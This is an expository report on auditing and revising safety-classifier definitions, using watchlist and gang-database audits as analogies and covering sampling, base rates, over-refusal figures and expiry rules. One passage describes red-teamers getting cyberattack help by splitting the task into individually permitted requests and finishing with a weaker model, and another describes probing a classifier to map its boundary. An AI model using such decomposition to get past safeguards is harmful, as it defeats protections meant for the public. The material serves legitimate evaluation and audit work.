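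Rodney Scott, the commissioner of US Customs and Border Protection, told The Washington Times that the increase came from properly identifying dangerous people "who were always there". He defended the designations by saying that the cartels have killed more Americans than many ideological terrorist groups have, and that they have command structures and use violence and intimidation to gain political influence.

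Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, suspects that many of the people flagged have only a remote connection to a cartel, such as a relative who belongs to one or a family that paid one under pressure. She infers this from the size of the numbers and from how the government has traced associates of associates in other settings. Her evidence explains how over-inclusion could happen, but doesn't establish how often it did. Tricia Bacon, a professor at American University, points out that the government already tracked cartel members as international criminals, and that border checks should have flagged them before the change. If so, the number of dangerous people whom officers can recognise has grown much less than the number of terrorism matches. Bacon also thinks that agencies may be collecting more intelligence on the cartels, which would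 add names even if the definition had stayed the same.

Whether this is specification drift depends on the purpose of the list. If the purpose now includes stopping cartel violence, the government widened the definition deliberately to match, but the encounter count doesn't show how many people with weak connections were also added. The count would be more useful if the government also published how many of the 957 people would have matched under the old definition.

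The definition has continued to widen. In July 2026 the U.S. government designated two more Mexican groups, in addition to the six already designated, according to CBS News' *U.S. designates 2 more Mexican cartels as foreign terrorist organizations*. AS/COA's *Trump's Terrorist Designations* puts the total for the region at about 20. Even a comparison between the first and second halves of 2026 will therefore mix a change in events with a change in the definition.

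An AI company could easily mislead itself in the same way. If it widens "toxic gases" to "hazardous household products" and blocked requests in the category rise sixteenfold, a manager who sees only the chart may conclude that far more users are trying to poison people. After a revision, the company should count flags under both definitions for the first month or so and mark the date of the change on every chart.

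### Applying a new standard to old entries

When a definition gets stricter, some existing entries no longer meet it, and they stay on the list unless somebody rechecks them. Widening a definition rarely causes problems with existing entries, because whatever qualified before still does.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB, 2025) recommended that agencies refine what they count as "current" information about a person on the government's watchlist, review the list regularly, and apply any revised standard retroactively to everyone on it. Just Security argues that the board's call for more consistent methods casts doubt on the reviews of the list that the government has long called comprehensive.

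The board's full report also says that identification criteria from 2023 had been applied to the whole list by May 2024. That revision is different from the one the board recommends, which is a future change to what counts as current information. The identification criteria cover whether a record has enough detail to pick out the right person. A record with a full name and date of birth can meet them even if the reason for suspecting that person is 15 years old.

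The earlier revision shows that the government can apply a new standard to the entire list within a year or so. But that revision was probably easier, because a computer can check whether a record contains a date of birth, while a person has to read the file to decide whether old information still supports a suspicion. The review of the No Fly List that began in 2006 was closer to what the board has in mind, and it took about six months. The full watchlist now covers about 14 times as many people as that list had records.

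A company with only 80 entries in its taxonomy should apply a new standard to all of them, starting with the ones that produce the most flags. Suppose it decides that every new entry must describe something the assistant might do rather than just name a subject. If it exempts existing entries, "toxic gases" stays in force while a reviewer rejects "toxic liquids" for only naming a subject.

An old entry may fail a stricter evidence test only because nobody wrote the evidence down, and deleting it could leave a gap in the list. The entry's owner should have a few weeks to supply the evidence or rewrite the entry before anyone removes it.

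### A procedure for making changes

Each version of the definition should have a single number that covers the policy text, labels, model, threshold and test set, and the system should record that number with every decision. When a user complains about a refusal, the team can then tell whether the rule behind it is still in force. The team also needs a list of everyone who holds a copy of the definition and the version they run.

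Whoever revises a definition should first write down the reasons for the change, the case that prompted it, who approved it, and which decisions it should alter. The expected effect should be specific enough for a test to prove it wrong, such as "Questions about cleaning safely should now pass, and requests for help gassing someone should still fail."

The team can then test the prediction in two ways. The first is to write matched pairs of requests, as Song and colleagues did with policies, and count how many the classifier judges correctly under both the old rule and the new one. The team should also include requests whose verdict should stay the same. The second is to run both versions on stored traffic. Suppose that out of 100,000 requests the old version blocks 400, the new one blocks 310, and only 270 are blocked by both. The new version then allows 130 requests that the old one blocked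 and blocks 40 that the old one allowed. The net drop of 90 looks about right for a narrower rule, but it hides the 40 new refusals, which nobody intended. Someone should read all 170 requests on which the versions differ, which takes about a morning.

With a conventional classifier, some of those differences may be unrelated to the rule, because retraining a model usually changes a few borderline verdicts even when the labels stay the same. The team can check this by training a second model in the same way on the old labels. If that model also blocks most of the 40 requests, the new wording did not cause those blocks.

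Finally, the team should keep the previous text, model and threshold together so that it can restore all of them at once. It should also decide in advance what would trigger a rollback, such as a doubling of complaints or a single answer that helps a poisoner. It also helps to make only one change per version. If the version that narrows the bleach rule also adds a dangerous new pool disinfectant, rolling it back to fix a problem with the bleach rule will remove the disinfectant too.

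## Auditing a definition and its entries

An audit is a search for mistakes that nobody has reported, whereas a revision usually starts from a mistake that somebody has noticed, such as the refusal about vinegar and bleach. The auditors choose what to sample, draw the sample, judge each item, work out what caused the errors, and report what they found.

### Choosing what to sample

Auditors can sample the entries in the definition, the requests that the classifier flagged, or the requests that it let through.

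| What the auditors sample | What they can find | What they will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | Stale entries, vague wording, entries without evidence or an owner | How many requests each entry affects, and anything absent from the list |
| Flagged requests | Over-inclusion and classifier errors, in proportion to how often users run into them | Dangerous requests that got through, and entries that nothing has triggered |
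| Unflagged requests | Omissions, and violations that the classifier failed to recognise | Wrong refusals |

Auditors can read all of a taxonomy with 80 entries, but sampling makes sense for a list of several thousand terms or substances. Sampling entries gives one that blocks a thousand questions a day the same weight as one that has never matched anything, so the auditors should also look at flagged requests.

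Only unflagged requests show which dangers the system lets through. Auditors can take these from the logs, or write test requests from an independent list of dangers and see which go unflagged. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General did something similar to the second method in 2007, when it checked the watchlist records of 49 known terrorists, including 39 whose names came from sources such as the FBI's Most Wanted list and newspaper articles. A company could ask a poisons information centre which gases put people in hospital last year, write a request about misusing each one, and check whether the classifier flags it.

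### Drawing the sample

Auditors who pick items that look suspicious will find errors quickly, but they won't learn how common errors are. The Inspector General's auditors chose their records by judgement, which suits a search for weak procedures, but their percentages don't apply to the whole watchlist. To estimate a rate, auditors need to draw a random sample themselves. They should also limit how many requests they take from any one user, because someone who rewords a refused question 30 times could otherwise fill a tenth of the sample.

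Suppose a list names 5,000 substances. The auditors draw 300 at random and find no good reason for 24 of them, so their best estimate is that 8% of the list is unjustified. A different 300 would have given a slightly different figure, so they also need a range. One standard method, the Wilson interval, keeps every true rate p that is close enough to the result for luck to explain the gap:

|0.08 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 300)

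The square root is the typical error from sampling 300 entries, and the factor of 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. The condition holds for rates from about 5.4% to 11.6%, or 270 to 580 entries on this list. Halving that range would require sampling about four times as many entries, and the auditors' time is probably better spent finding out how the 24 got onto the list.

If an audit finds no unjustified entries in a random sample of 60, the true rate could still be near 5%. At a rate of 5%, a sample of that size would contain no unjustified entries about one time in 22, since 0.95 to the power of 60 is roughly 0.046. Dividing three by the sample size, a shortcut known as the rule of three, gives nearly the same upper limit on the rate.

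*BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screen for AI agents that design genetic changes. The screen refused none of 288 legitimate research requests, and the paper reports a 95% confidence upper bound of 1.03% on the refusal rate. Without that bound, readers could easily assume that the screen never refuses legitimate requests.

### Two questions for each flag

For every flagged request, the auditors should ask whether it fits the written definition and whether it fits the purpose. They can answer the second question only if somebody has written the purpose down, which is why the entry record has a field for the harm to prevent.

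Suppose they judge 200 flags.

| Fits the written definition | Fits the purpose | Flags | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90 | Nothing |
| Yes | No | 70 | Change the definition, then relabel and retrain |
| No | Usually not | 40 | Correct the labels or the training |

A company that checks flags only against its policy would report that 160 of these, or 80%, are correct. Only 90, or 45%, are correct on both questions. Retraining on the same text can remove only the 40 flags that don't match the policy. Even if it removed all 40, 70 of the remaining 160 flags would still be wrong.

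A few of the 40 may serve the purpose by luck. For example, the classifier may have blocked someone who wanted to drive a neighbour out with fumes from the new pool disinfectant. No entry names that disinfectant, but the request resembled others about bleach. Better training on the same text might remove that flag too. The auditors should record the missing disinfectant as an omission, so that the entry's owner can add it before anyone retrains the model.

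The same questions can be asked about requests the classifier did not flag. If such a request fits the definition's purpose but not its text, the definition has an omission. If it fits both, the classifier made an error.

A deliberate safety margin makes the second question harder to answer. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months, and that the company accepted wrongly blocking many questions to keep the model away from people developing biological weapons. The rule covered a question about photosynthesis, even though such a question didn't pose the danger it was meant to prevent. Anthropic knew about this gap and chose it, so it was not drift.

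Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, generated new training data from it, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but doesn't publish a miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether it now lets through questions it should still block.

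Auditors should count flags inside a deliberate margin separately from definition errors. They should also check that someone is responsible for the margin and has set a date to review it, because a temporary precaution can easily become permanent.

### Checking the judges

The people who judge the sample can be wrong too. They should not know what the classifier decided, so it helps to mix flagged and unflagged requests. Two people should judge each item independently and count their disagreements, as annotators should.

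Planting items with known answers shows how much the judges miss. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026), three outside annotators judged whether 72 arguments were valid, under rules fixed in advance. The researchers had slipped in eight known fallacies. Two annotators caught seven of them and the third caught six, so careful people with clear rules still missed one planted case in six. An audit may therefore find few errors partly because its judges missed some.

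An apparent error may also come from the reference labels. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tests language models that check answers against source documents. Reviewers examined 25 flags that the study's labels counted as false positives and confirmed none as a false alarm. In 22 cases the model had found a real error, but the labels tracked only a different, planted falsehood and so covered less than the task. Two more were labelling mistakes, and one was unclear. If a safety team's test set has the same fault, the team could spend weeks training a classifier to stop making correct decisions.

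Once auditors have confirmed the errors, they should look for what the errors have in common, because a precision figure alone doesn't show what to change. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) audits a filter that finds refusals in language models' answers by searching for stock phrases. Hand-coding, blind to the model and the matched phrase, confirmed 63 of 67 flagged answers as refusals, a precision of 94% (interval 85% to 98%). In all four errors, the phrase appeared in the middle of a full answer. All 54 answers that opened with a stock phrase were refusals, as were nine of the other 13. Flagging only answers that opened with such a phrase would therefore have avoided the four errors but missed those nine refusals.

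Language models can do much of the judging, but a model may make the same mistakes as the classifier it is judging or the model that wrote the test. When Waibl and colleagues first ran BELLS-O, their benchmark of safety filters, a small Mistral model detected a suspiciously high 97% of the harmful items, some of which another Mistral model had written. After the researchers had a model from outside the test paraphrase those items, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. Auditors should therefore choose a judge from a different model family and have people check a sample of its verdicts.

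### When the danger is rare

In the invented sample, 45% of flags were right on both counts. The share is probably far lower for the most serious dangers, because very few people ask about them with harmful intent.

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. Its classifier detects 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, so it catches 95 dangerous requests and also flags about 10,000 harmless ones. The share of flags that are right is:

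95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.94%

More than 99 flags in 100 are wrong, even though the classifier misjudges very little of the total traffic. It may still be worth using, because it refuses only one harmless request in a thousand and the 95 catches could matter a great deal if the danger is a chemical attack. But nobody should treat a flag from such a system as evidence that the user meant harm.

If someone then adds an over-broad entry on household products that raises the false-positive rate by 0.05 percentage points, there will be 5,000 more refusals, a 50% increase. Overall accuracy falls only from 99.90% to 99.85%, a change most people would attribute to noise. Accuracy is close to useless here, because a classifier that never flagged anything would score 99.999%.

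Auditors would find the entry almost immediately by sampling flags. It now accounts for about a third of all flags, so a random sample of 300 should include roughly 100 based on it. This requires the system to record which entry each flag was based on.

Omissions are much harder to find by sampling. The five dangerous requests that the classifier missed are among nearly 10 million unflagged ones. If the auditors read 10,000 of those at random, their chance of seeing even one of the five is about 0.5%. They could instead ask a language model to pick out every unflagged request that has anything to do with poisonous gas. If the model selects 5,000 requests, including the five, reading them all is tedious but possible. However, this search finds only dangers that fit the instruction, so it does not help with dangers that nobody has thought of.

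Some teams set the threshold to keep the flag rate fixed, which can also conceal over-inclusion. If the team raises the threshold to return to its target rate, the extra flags from the household-products entry will displace others, possibly including some of the 95 correct ones. The total number of flags then stays steady even though the classifier catches fewer poisoners.

The auditors' report should therefore give counts for each entry, with definition errors and classifier errors in separate columns. It should also state how the auditors drew the sample, which version of the definition was in force, how wide the intervals are, and exactly what "false positive" means. *BioFirewall* reports that its screen wrongly flagged 6.8% of 605 harmless genes, but it puts another 120 genes that are sensitive to changes in dosage in a separate group, where it counts a flag as correct. The screen flagged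 all 120, and counting those flags as wrong would raise the rate to about 22%.

### What companies and researchers have published

AI companies publish many figures on wrong refusals, but most describe the model without its surrounding classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test with harmless questions on sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them when developers' software called the model directly, and 0.34% on the company's own website. Its predecessor, Fable 5, refused 0.01% and 0.59%, respectively. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so the figures exclude any refusals those safeguards cause.

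Outside testers who used Fable 5 with its classifier switched on got very different results. In June 2026, the anonymous *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested Fable 5 and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 120 exam questions. Opus answered every question, while Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43, or 36%. They blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one on natural selection in giraffes, and none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics.

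The 36% depends heavily on the mix of subjects, which the tester chose partly for being close to the classifier's targets. The tester also used just the first 15 questions in each subject. If we treat those as a random sample, the classifier would be very unlikely to block all 15 school biology questions, as it did, unless it blocked more than about 80% of such questions in general. The tester also emphasizes that the classifier blocked more questions in school biology than in virology, where it blocked 11 of 15, but a gap of four questions in samples this small could well be chance.

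Named testers found much the same pattern. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 passed about 8% of the tasks in the firm's main index to a weaker model, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The anonymous tester, however, saw no blocks on 15 computer security questions, perhaps because they were textbook questions rather than practical tasks.

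Anthropic does compare block rates between models for its newer cybersecurity classifiers, but in charts. The system card defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which is close to the second of the two questions. To measure them, however, the company had a language model use a policy to decide which sessions were purely defensive. If the policy defines "defensive" too narrowly, the language model's decisions will be wrong in the same way.

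OpenAI publishes even less that an auditor could use. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones and concludes that the new model does better on both than its predecessors. OpenAI ran the safety evaluations without system-level safeguards and built the main benchmarks from cases that earlier models had handled badly. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Hard cases are a sensible way to compare two models, but they can't show how often ordinary users are wrongly refused.

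The best published figure from real traffic comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic researchers describe a newer version of the company's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In December 2025, they ran it as a shadow deployment on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring requests without affecting users. It flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the system Sharma and colleagues had described a year earlier.

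Both figures are the share of all requests flagged, including any flagged correctly. The share flagged wrongly is therefore at most 0.05%, however "wrong" is defined, or 5,000 refusals in 10 million requests. But a low average can hide a high rate for a few users. The researchers mention that one component of the system, a low-compute probe that reads the model's internal state, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If chemists send one request in a thousand and receive most of the flags, up to half of their requests could be blocked.

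Independent comparisons of filters may include too few harmless items to measure low false-positive rates precisely. In the content-moderation part of BELLS-O, the leading systems detected about 93% to 96% of harmful material, with false-positive rates of 0% to 1.7% on users' requests and 0% to 6.9% on models' answers. But Waibl and colleagues measured these false-positive rates on only 300 harmless items, and repeating the test five times did not add new ones. By the rule of three, a filter that flags none of 300 harmless items could still have a true false-positive rate of 1%, which would mean 100,000 wrong flags on 10 million harmless requests.

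The 300 items were also unambiguously harmless, because the benchmark leaves out borderline material and real traffic. An over-broad definition causes most of its errors in borderline cases. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* illustrates how much the choice of harmless items can matter. A classifier trained to spot fallacies had a false-positive rate of about 17% on an existing benchmark, but 57% (30 out of 53) on sound arguments that used the same patterns of reasoning as the fallacies. A safety filter that rarely flags cake recipes could similarly have a high false-positive rate on harmless questions about bleach.

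None of these tests is an audit of a definition. As of December 2026, no AI laboratory appears to have published an outside audit that checks entries or flags against both the text and the purpose of its target definitions. Anthropic asked outside experts for feedback on its new biology rules, which is a good step, but it published neither the feedback nor the rules. The Oversight Board's review of Meta's rule on "shaheed" is a closer precedent, although it concerned a social media company and a single word.

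Outside testers have found a possible gap in a policy while looking for something else. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help with software attacks and reported 11 possible successes. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one was a permitted repair of a vulnerability and that in the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests its policy also permits. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working attack, after a second, weaker model supplied the missing parts. Judged against the policy, the classifier made no mistake. Whether the policy has a gap depends on how much Fable 5.1's responses contributed to the attacks. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have done about as much without Fable 5.1, and an independent auditor could test that.

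### Who should audit, and what they need to see

The person who owns an entry should not audit it. That rules out the policy writer, and probably anyone whose bonus depends on the number of complaints or dangerous answers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes three arrangements: a team inside the company, an outside firm, or an internal head of audit who brings in external specialists. It includes refusal systems and other safeguards among the things such a team could examine.

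A mix of inside and outside auditors seems the best fit for a target definition. An insider knows why the rule against toxic gases grew and can find the old workbook with the previous wording. An outside toxicologist can better judge whether an answer about drain cleaner would help a poisoner. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, expects outside assessment to be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a company may lack the data or expertise.

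An internal audit can improve a definition, but outsiders have little reason to trust its findings. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues call for third parties to verify companies' safety and security claims with deep, secure access to non-public information. They propose four levels of assurance, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. A paid outside auditor isn't automatically independent, since one that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. It would help if the company and the auditors agreed on the questions and sampling method in advance, and if the company committed to publishing the results whatever they were.

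To apply the two-question test, auditors need the full definition currently running, including the entry records, and stored requests with their verdicts. They also need to be able to submit their own requests and see the scores as well as the final verdicts. User complaints are useful leads. If the company supplies only a selection of flags, the auditors cannot calculate a rate.

Stored requests may contain medical details, business secrets or confessions. When Anthropic measured its cybersecurity classifiers, it had a language model grade some of the traffic and combined the results in a way meant to preserve users' privacy. Auditors could do the same and check the grader on requests from users who have agreed to let humans read them. This is a compromise, because volunteers are unlikely to be typical users and few poisoners will volunteer.

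Companies can reasonably object that outside access would expose sensitive definitions. A list of prohibited substances might suggest options to a poisoner, and a precise account of what the classifier blocks would also reveal what it allows. Secrecy can't fully prevent the second problem, because anyone can learn a good deal by sending requests and seeing which ones are blocked. The anonymous tester mapped much of Fable 5's biology boundary with 120 questions. But probing takes effort and can get an account banned, so secrecy still offers some protection.

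The risk also depends on the kind of access. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, drew on 39 experts to produce a matrix of access types, their risks, and ways to reduce those risks. An auditor with a security clearance could read the dangerous entries in a target definition on the company's premises and leave without a copy. The entries on household cleaners need no such precautions. The findings can still be public, as they were in the Inspector General's watchlist audits, where the office published its numbers and methods and blacked out the sensitive details.

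Companies can also publish summaries. Anthropic has described four categories of cybersecurity use that its classifiers distinguish, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly benign. A summary like this lets outsiders debate the purpose, such as whether searching for flaws in one's own software should be permitted, but it is much less useful for finding errors in the wording. Nobody who saw only SingGuard's short phrase "political advocacy" could have known that the longer version said "subversive", so at least one person outside the team needs to read the full text.

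## Setting review dates and expiry rules

An audit may find that the entry for a reformulated drain cleaner is stale, but by then the classifier may have blocked harmless questions about it for years. A date in the entry record can prompt somebody to check the entry sooner. Under a scheduled review, somebody should check the entry by that date, but it stays on the list unless they remove it. Under an expiry rule, sometimes called a sunset rule, the entry lapses on that date unless somebody renews it with reasons.

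A scheduled review and an expiry rule give the same result if a careful reviewer looks at the entry on time. They differ when nobody does, perhaps because the entry's owner has left the company and the reminder went to an inbox that no one reads. The drain cleaner then stays on the list under a scheduled review but drops off it under an expiry rule. If a company sets dates without deciding what happens after a missed review, entries stay on the list, because software doesn't delete them unless it's programmed to.

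### How many entries go stale between checks

Suppose that sound entries go stale at a constant rate d per year. At d = 0.1, roughly one sound entry in ten goes stale each year. The chance that an entry has gone stale t years after its last check is:

1 − e^(−dt)

If each entry comes up every T years and the dates are evenly spread, then at any moment the time since the last check is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T. The average stale share of the list is therefore the average of that chance over the whole interval:

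(1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−dt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−dT)) / (dT)

For a list of 4,000 entries and d = 0.1, this gives:

| Time between checks | Average stale share | Stale entries at any moment | Checks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.8% | about 190 | 4,000 |
| 2 years | 9.4% | about 370 | 2,000 |
| 5 years | 21% | about 850 | 800 |
| 10 years | 37% | about 1,470 | 400 |

Checking entries more often brings diminishing returns. Moving from a check every ten years to one every five takes 400 more checks a year and clears about 620 stale entries from the list. Moving from a check every two years to one every year takes 2,000 more checks a year and clears only about 180.

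The formula assumes that the reviewer removes every stale entry and keeps every sound one. It also assumes that the list stays the same size, with a sound new entry replacing each one removed. The stale share will be lower than the formula predicts if the list grows quickly with good entries, but there will be more bad entries than predicted if it grows with carelessly chosen ones. If the company checks the whole list on one day every five years, the stale share still averages 21% over the cycle, but it climbs to 39% just before the next check.

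The least certain number is d, and it will differ between kinds of entry. Brand names probably go stale faster than chemical reactions. A company can estimate d from its own audits by looking at entries that reviewers last confirmed at about the same time. If 18% of the entries confirmed two years ago are now stale, then d = −ln(0.82)/2, or about 0.1.

The same arithmetic helps in choosing what happens to an entry when nobody checks it. Suppose owners overlook one due date in five, whether or not the entry is still sound. With five-yearly checks on 4,000 entries, they overlook 160 a year, of which about 63 are stale and 97 are sound. All 160 stay on the list under a scheduled review and are dropped under an expiry rule. With yearly checks, owners overlook 800, of which only about 76 are stale. An expiry rule would then drop more than nine sound entries for every stale one, so it would make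 sense only if a stale entry did far more damage than a missing one. Very short expiry periods are therefore riskier than they look, unless the company is sure that somebody will do the checks.

### Reviews that leave the entry in place

Governments have used both defaults, at intervals from six months to five years.

| List | Longest time between checks | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| US persons on the terrorist watchlist | Six months | The entry stays |
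| US list of dangerous biological agents | Two years | The entry stays |
| Shared US police intelligence files | Five years | The entry should go |
| EU sanctions on people and organisations over Russia's war in Ukraine | Six months | The entry lapses |

The Threat Screening Center's time frames call for a review of US persons on the watchlist twice a year. GAO found that the Center didn't monitor whether it met those time frames, so a late review could easily go unnoticed. Center officials told GAO that someone whose circumstances had changed could come off the list when new or exculpatory information arrived, but a person who quietly cut ties with a suspect years ago may not generate any such information.

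The six-monthly schedule also covers only a small part of the list. Reviewing the 6,000 or so Americans on it twice a year takes about 12,000 checks, while doing the same for all of the more than one million people listed would take over two million. It's reasonable to give citizens and permanent residents priority, but a foreign traveller's record can go stale just as fast.

The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 requires the US health and agriculture departments to review their lists of dangerous biological agents at least every two years. An agent stays listed until the departments change the regulations, which can take much longer. A review that opened for public comment in March 2020 led to a final rule only in December 2024. That rule removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock. Researchers had blamed their listing for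 slowing work on vaccines. While the review was under way, the health department added a group of laboratory-made coronaviruses through an interim rule that took effect immediately.

Some of that imbalance is sensible, since wrongly removing an agent could help somebody start an epidemic, while wrongly keeping one mostly wastes researchers' time and money. But a company that copies the two-year interval should set a deadline for the decision as well as the review. Otherwise an entry can stay in force for years after a reviewer finds that it is out of date.

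### The five-year rule in Texas

*Criminal Intelligence Systems Operating Policies* (2009), the part of the Code of Federal Regulations that covers shared police intelligence files, comes closer to an expiry rule. Police must confirm that a record still meets the criteria for inclusion before its retention period ends, and that period can't exceed five years.

Texas follows this rule in its gang database, where police can list people they have never arrested. To keep an adult's record, an agency must check the supporting documents every five years to confirm that the person still meets the criteria. For children aged 10 to 16, the interval is two years. If the agency does nothing, the software should delete the record on its expiry date.

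*Follow-up Audit on the Department of Public Safety's Texas Gang Intelligence Database* (Texas State Auditor's Office, 2025) found that 7,199 of the 65,832 records (10.9%) had gone more than five years without this check. The overview puts the number unchecked for more than ten years at 1,245, but the detailed breakdown adds up to 1,579.

Of the overdue records, 6,545 were for people sentenced to prison. Texas law delays a record's expiry while the person is in prison, on the reasonable assumption that prisoners have little chance to show whether they have left a gang. The federal rule still requires a review every five years, so the department that runs the database added a separate due date for the review and an alert to the agency, but nothing happened if the agency ignored the alert. The auditors concluded that moving the expiry date beyond the review date had weakened the incentive to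 do the review.

In effect, Texas had turned an expiry rule into a scheduled review for one group of people, and that group accounted for 91% of the overdue records. The other 654 overdue records contained invalid or unreliable data, such as an impossible date. No record outside these two groups was overdue, partly because software that deletes unchecked records leaves none to count. That result doesn't show that the deleted records should have been deleted. Still, it is good evidence that a review reminder is a weak substitute for expiry when nothing happens to a record whose review is missed.

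The department also calculated the prison extension from the length of the sentence, not the time served, so a person released early on parole could remain in the database for years without a check. A company can make the same mistake by tying an entry's expiry to an event that it predicts but never confirms, such as the planned withdrawal of a product from sale.

### Purge dates in the year 9997

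California's gang database, CalGang, adopted the five-year limit voluntarily. Software would purge a person's record five years after the last entry of information suggesting gang membership, so each new entry extended the deadline. When the California State Auditor examined the database for *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016), it held records on more than 150,000 people. The auditors found 628 people whose purge dates lay beyond the five-year limit, including 257 whose records would remain for more than 100 years. In one case, someone had entered the year 9992 as the date of a piece of information, so the software scheduled that record for deletion in 9997.

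These were probably typing errors, and 628 records are only about 0.4% of the database. But a typing error in an expiry date is unusually likely to last, because it also delays the point at which someone would have noticed it. The company that built the software said it had blocked future dates in 2014, but blocking bad dates on new records doesn't correct the old ones, and 115 people with such dates were still in the database in June 2016. Texas had the same problem, including a record due to expire in 3003.

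The purge also sometimes failed. The California State Auditor searched for 104 records that should have been purged and found 12 still in the database because of a server fault that had lasted about two months. A separate programming error had kept three other people in the database seven to 13 years too long. An expiry rule needs a routine test to confirm that no entries are still active after their expiry date.

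Even a perfect purge would have left many unsupported records in place for up to five years. The auditors looked at 100 people whom four police agencies had listed and found inadequate support for including 13 of them. State guidelines required a yearly review of every record, but none of the four agencies did one, and key officials at three of them didn't know the guidelines existed. The database's administrators audited 330 records a year, so getting through the whole list would have taken them more than 450 years.

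The auditors recommended a complete review by September 2019. San Diego's police department completed its review, while other agencies said they lacked the resources, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2015-130 Recommendation 12 Responses*. The state's justice department later required every agency to review its older records by the end of 2022, six years after the audit.

Meanwhile, records continued to expire without extra staff. According to the California Department of Justice, the number of records fell from 24,031 in September 2022 to 9,948 in September 2025. In the first of those three years, the department counted 1,956 new records and 6,743 that the software had purged on expiry. Based on the totals, about 6,840 records left the database that year, nearly 99% of them through expiry. Police agencies granted four requests for removal.

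Some of those 6,743 purged records may still have been accurate. A record expires when the police have added nothing new about the person, who may have left the gang, moved away, or avoided attention. No figure shows how many of these people were still active gang members, or whether losing their records hampered an investigation. California's experience shows that expiry can shrink a list quickly, but not how much useful information is lost with the stale entries.

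### Renewing a whole list at once

EU sanctions on people and organisations over Russia's war in Ukraine have a much stricter expiry rule. They lapse after six months unless the member states agree unanimously to renew them. In March 2025 the governments renewed the list, which had more than 2,400 names, but removed three people who had died and, after Hungary had held up the agreement, left out four others.

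The deadline evidently made governments look at the list, since dead people can remain on other lists for years. But it also let a single government threaten every entry to get a few removed. A company can avoid this by giving each entry its own date and letting the entry's owner renew it without unanimous agreement. Separate dates also make it harder to renew thousands of entries with one signature.

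### When a lapsed entry was still needed

An expired entry may leave a real danger uncovered. Suppose the entry for a new pool disinfectant expires in August while the person responsible for the entry is on holiday. The next person who asks how to use its fumes to drive out a neighbour may get instructions. A stale entry or two would have done the company less harm than this gap.

An expired entry can switch from blocking requests to only logging them. The classifier still checks requests against the entry and records what it would have blocked, but lets them through. For a month or two, somebody reads a sample of those records. If all the sampled requests are from people who want to unblock a sink, the owner can delete the entry with some confidence. If several are about harming a neighbour, the owner can restore it the same day.

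Logging gives better evidence than an argument about what might happen, because it records the requests people actually send. But the team sees a logged request only after it has been answered. If the first one comes from a determined poisoner, the team will learn about the gap too late, so logging suits entries whose absence would cause limited or reversible harm.

When an entry expires, the running system also has to stop enforcing it. With a policy-conditioned classifier, the team can move the expired rule into a second copy of the policy whose results are only logged. With a conventional classifier, the team can immediately stop blocking on the entry's flags and retrain later, provided the system records which entry each flag was based on. Without that record, the team can't separate the expired entry's flags from the others, so the expiry date is little more than a reminder.

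### Renewals that nobody thinks about

Reviewers may also renew entries without reading them, particularly when they have 200 to review in a morning. The old errors then stay in the list under recent review dates, which is arguably worse than having no dates, because people will assume someone has checked the entries.

Something similar may have happened in California. A 2017 law suspended the use of CalGang until the state's justice department certified that police had reviewed their records and purged the unsupported ones. The attorney general certified this in March 2018. The department later told the California State Auditor that it had relied on targeted checks and a statistical sample rather than a complete review. Of 30 records from an audit in May 2018, 17 lacked support.

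The department replied that it had picked those 30 to illustrate passes and failures, so the 57% is not an error rate. The full May audit removed 55 of 460 records, or 12%. Some of those 55 may have been sound, because the department also removed records when an agency had failed to send the documents. But 12% is a lot for records that had supposedly just been reviewed.

Careless checking can cancel out the benefit of checking often. If reviewers miss half of the stale entries each time, the missed ones carry over and new ones join them. With yearly checks and d = 0.1, an entry's chance of being stale eventually cycles between about 9% just after a check and 17% just before the next. The average is 13%, about the same as for faultless checks every three years. A team that checks 4,000 entries a year and misses half of the stale ones would therefore get about the same result by checking 1,333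 a year without missing any.

Requiring a written reason for each renewal makes careless approval harder. The reason should refer to something the reviewer checked for that renewal, such as a recent incident report or the current label on the drain cleaner, rather than just say "still relevant". California now requires fresh evidence too. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Retention Period for Adult Records*, the five-year retention period restarts only if police add at least two further criteria, different from each other, and reasonable suspicion still holds.

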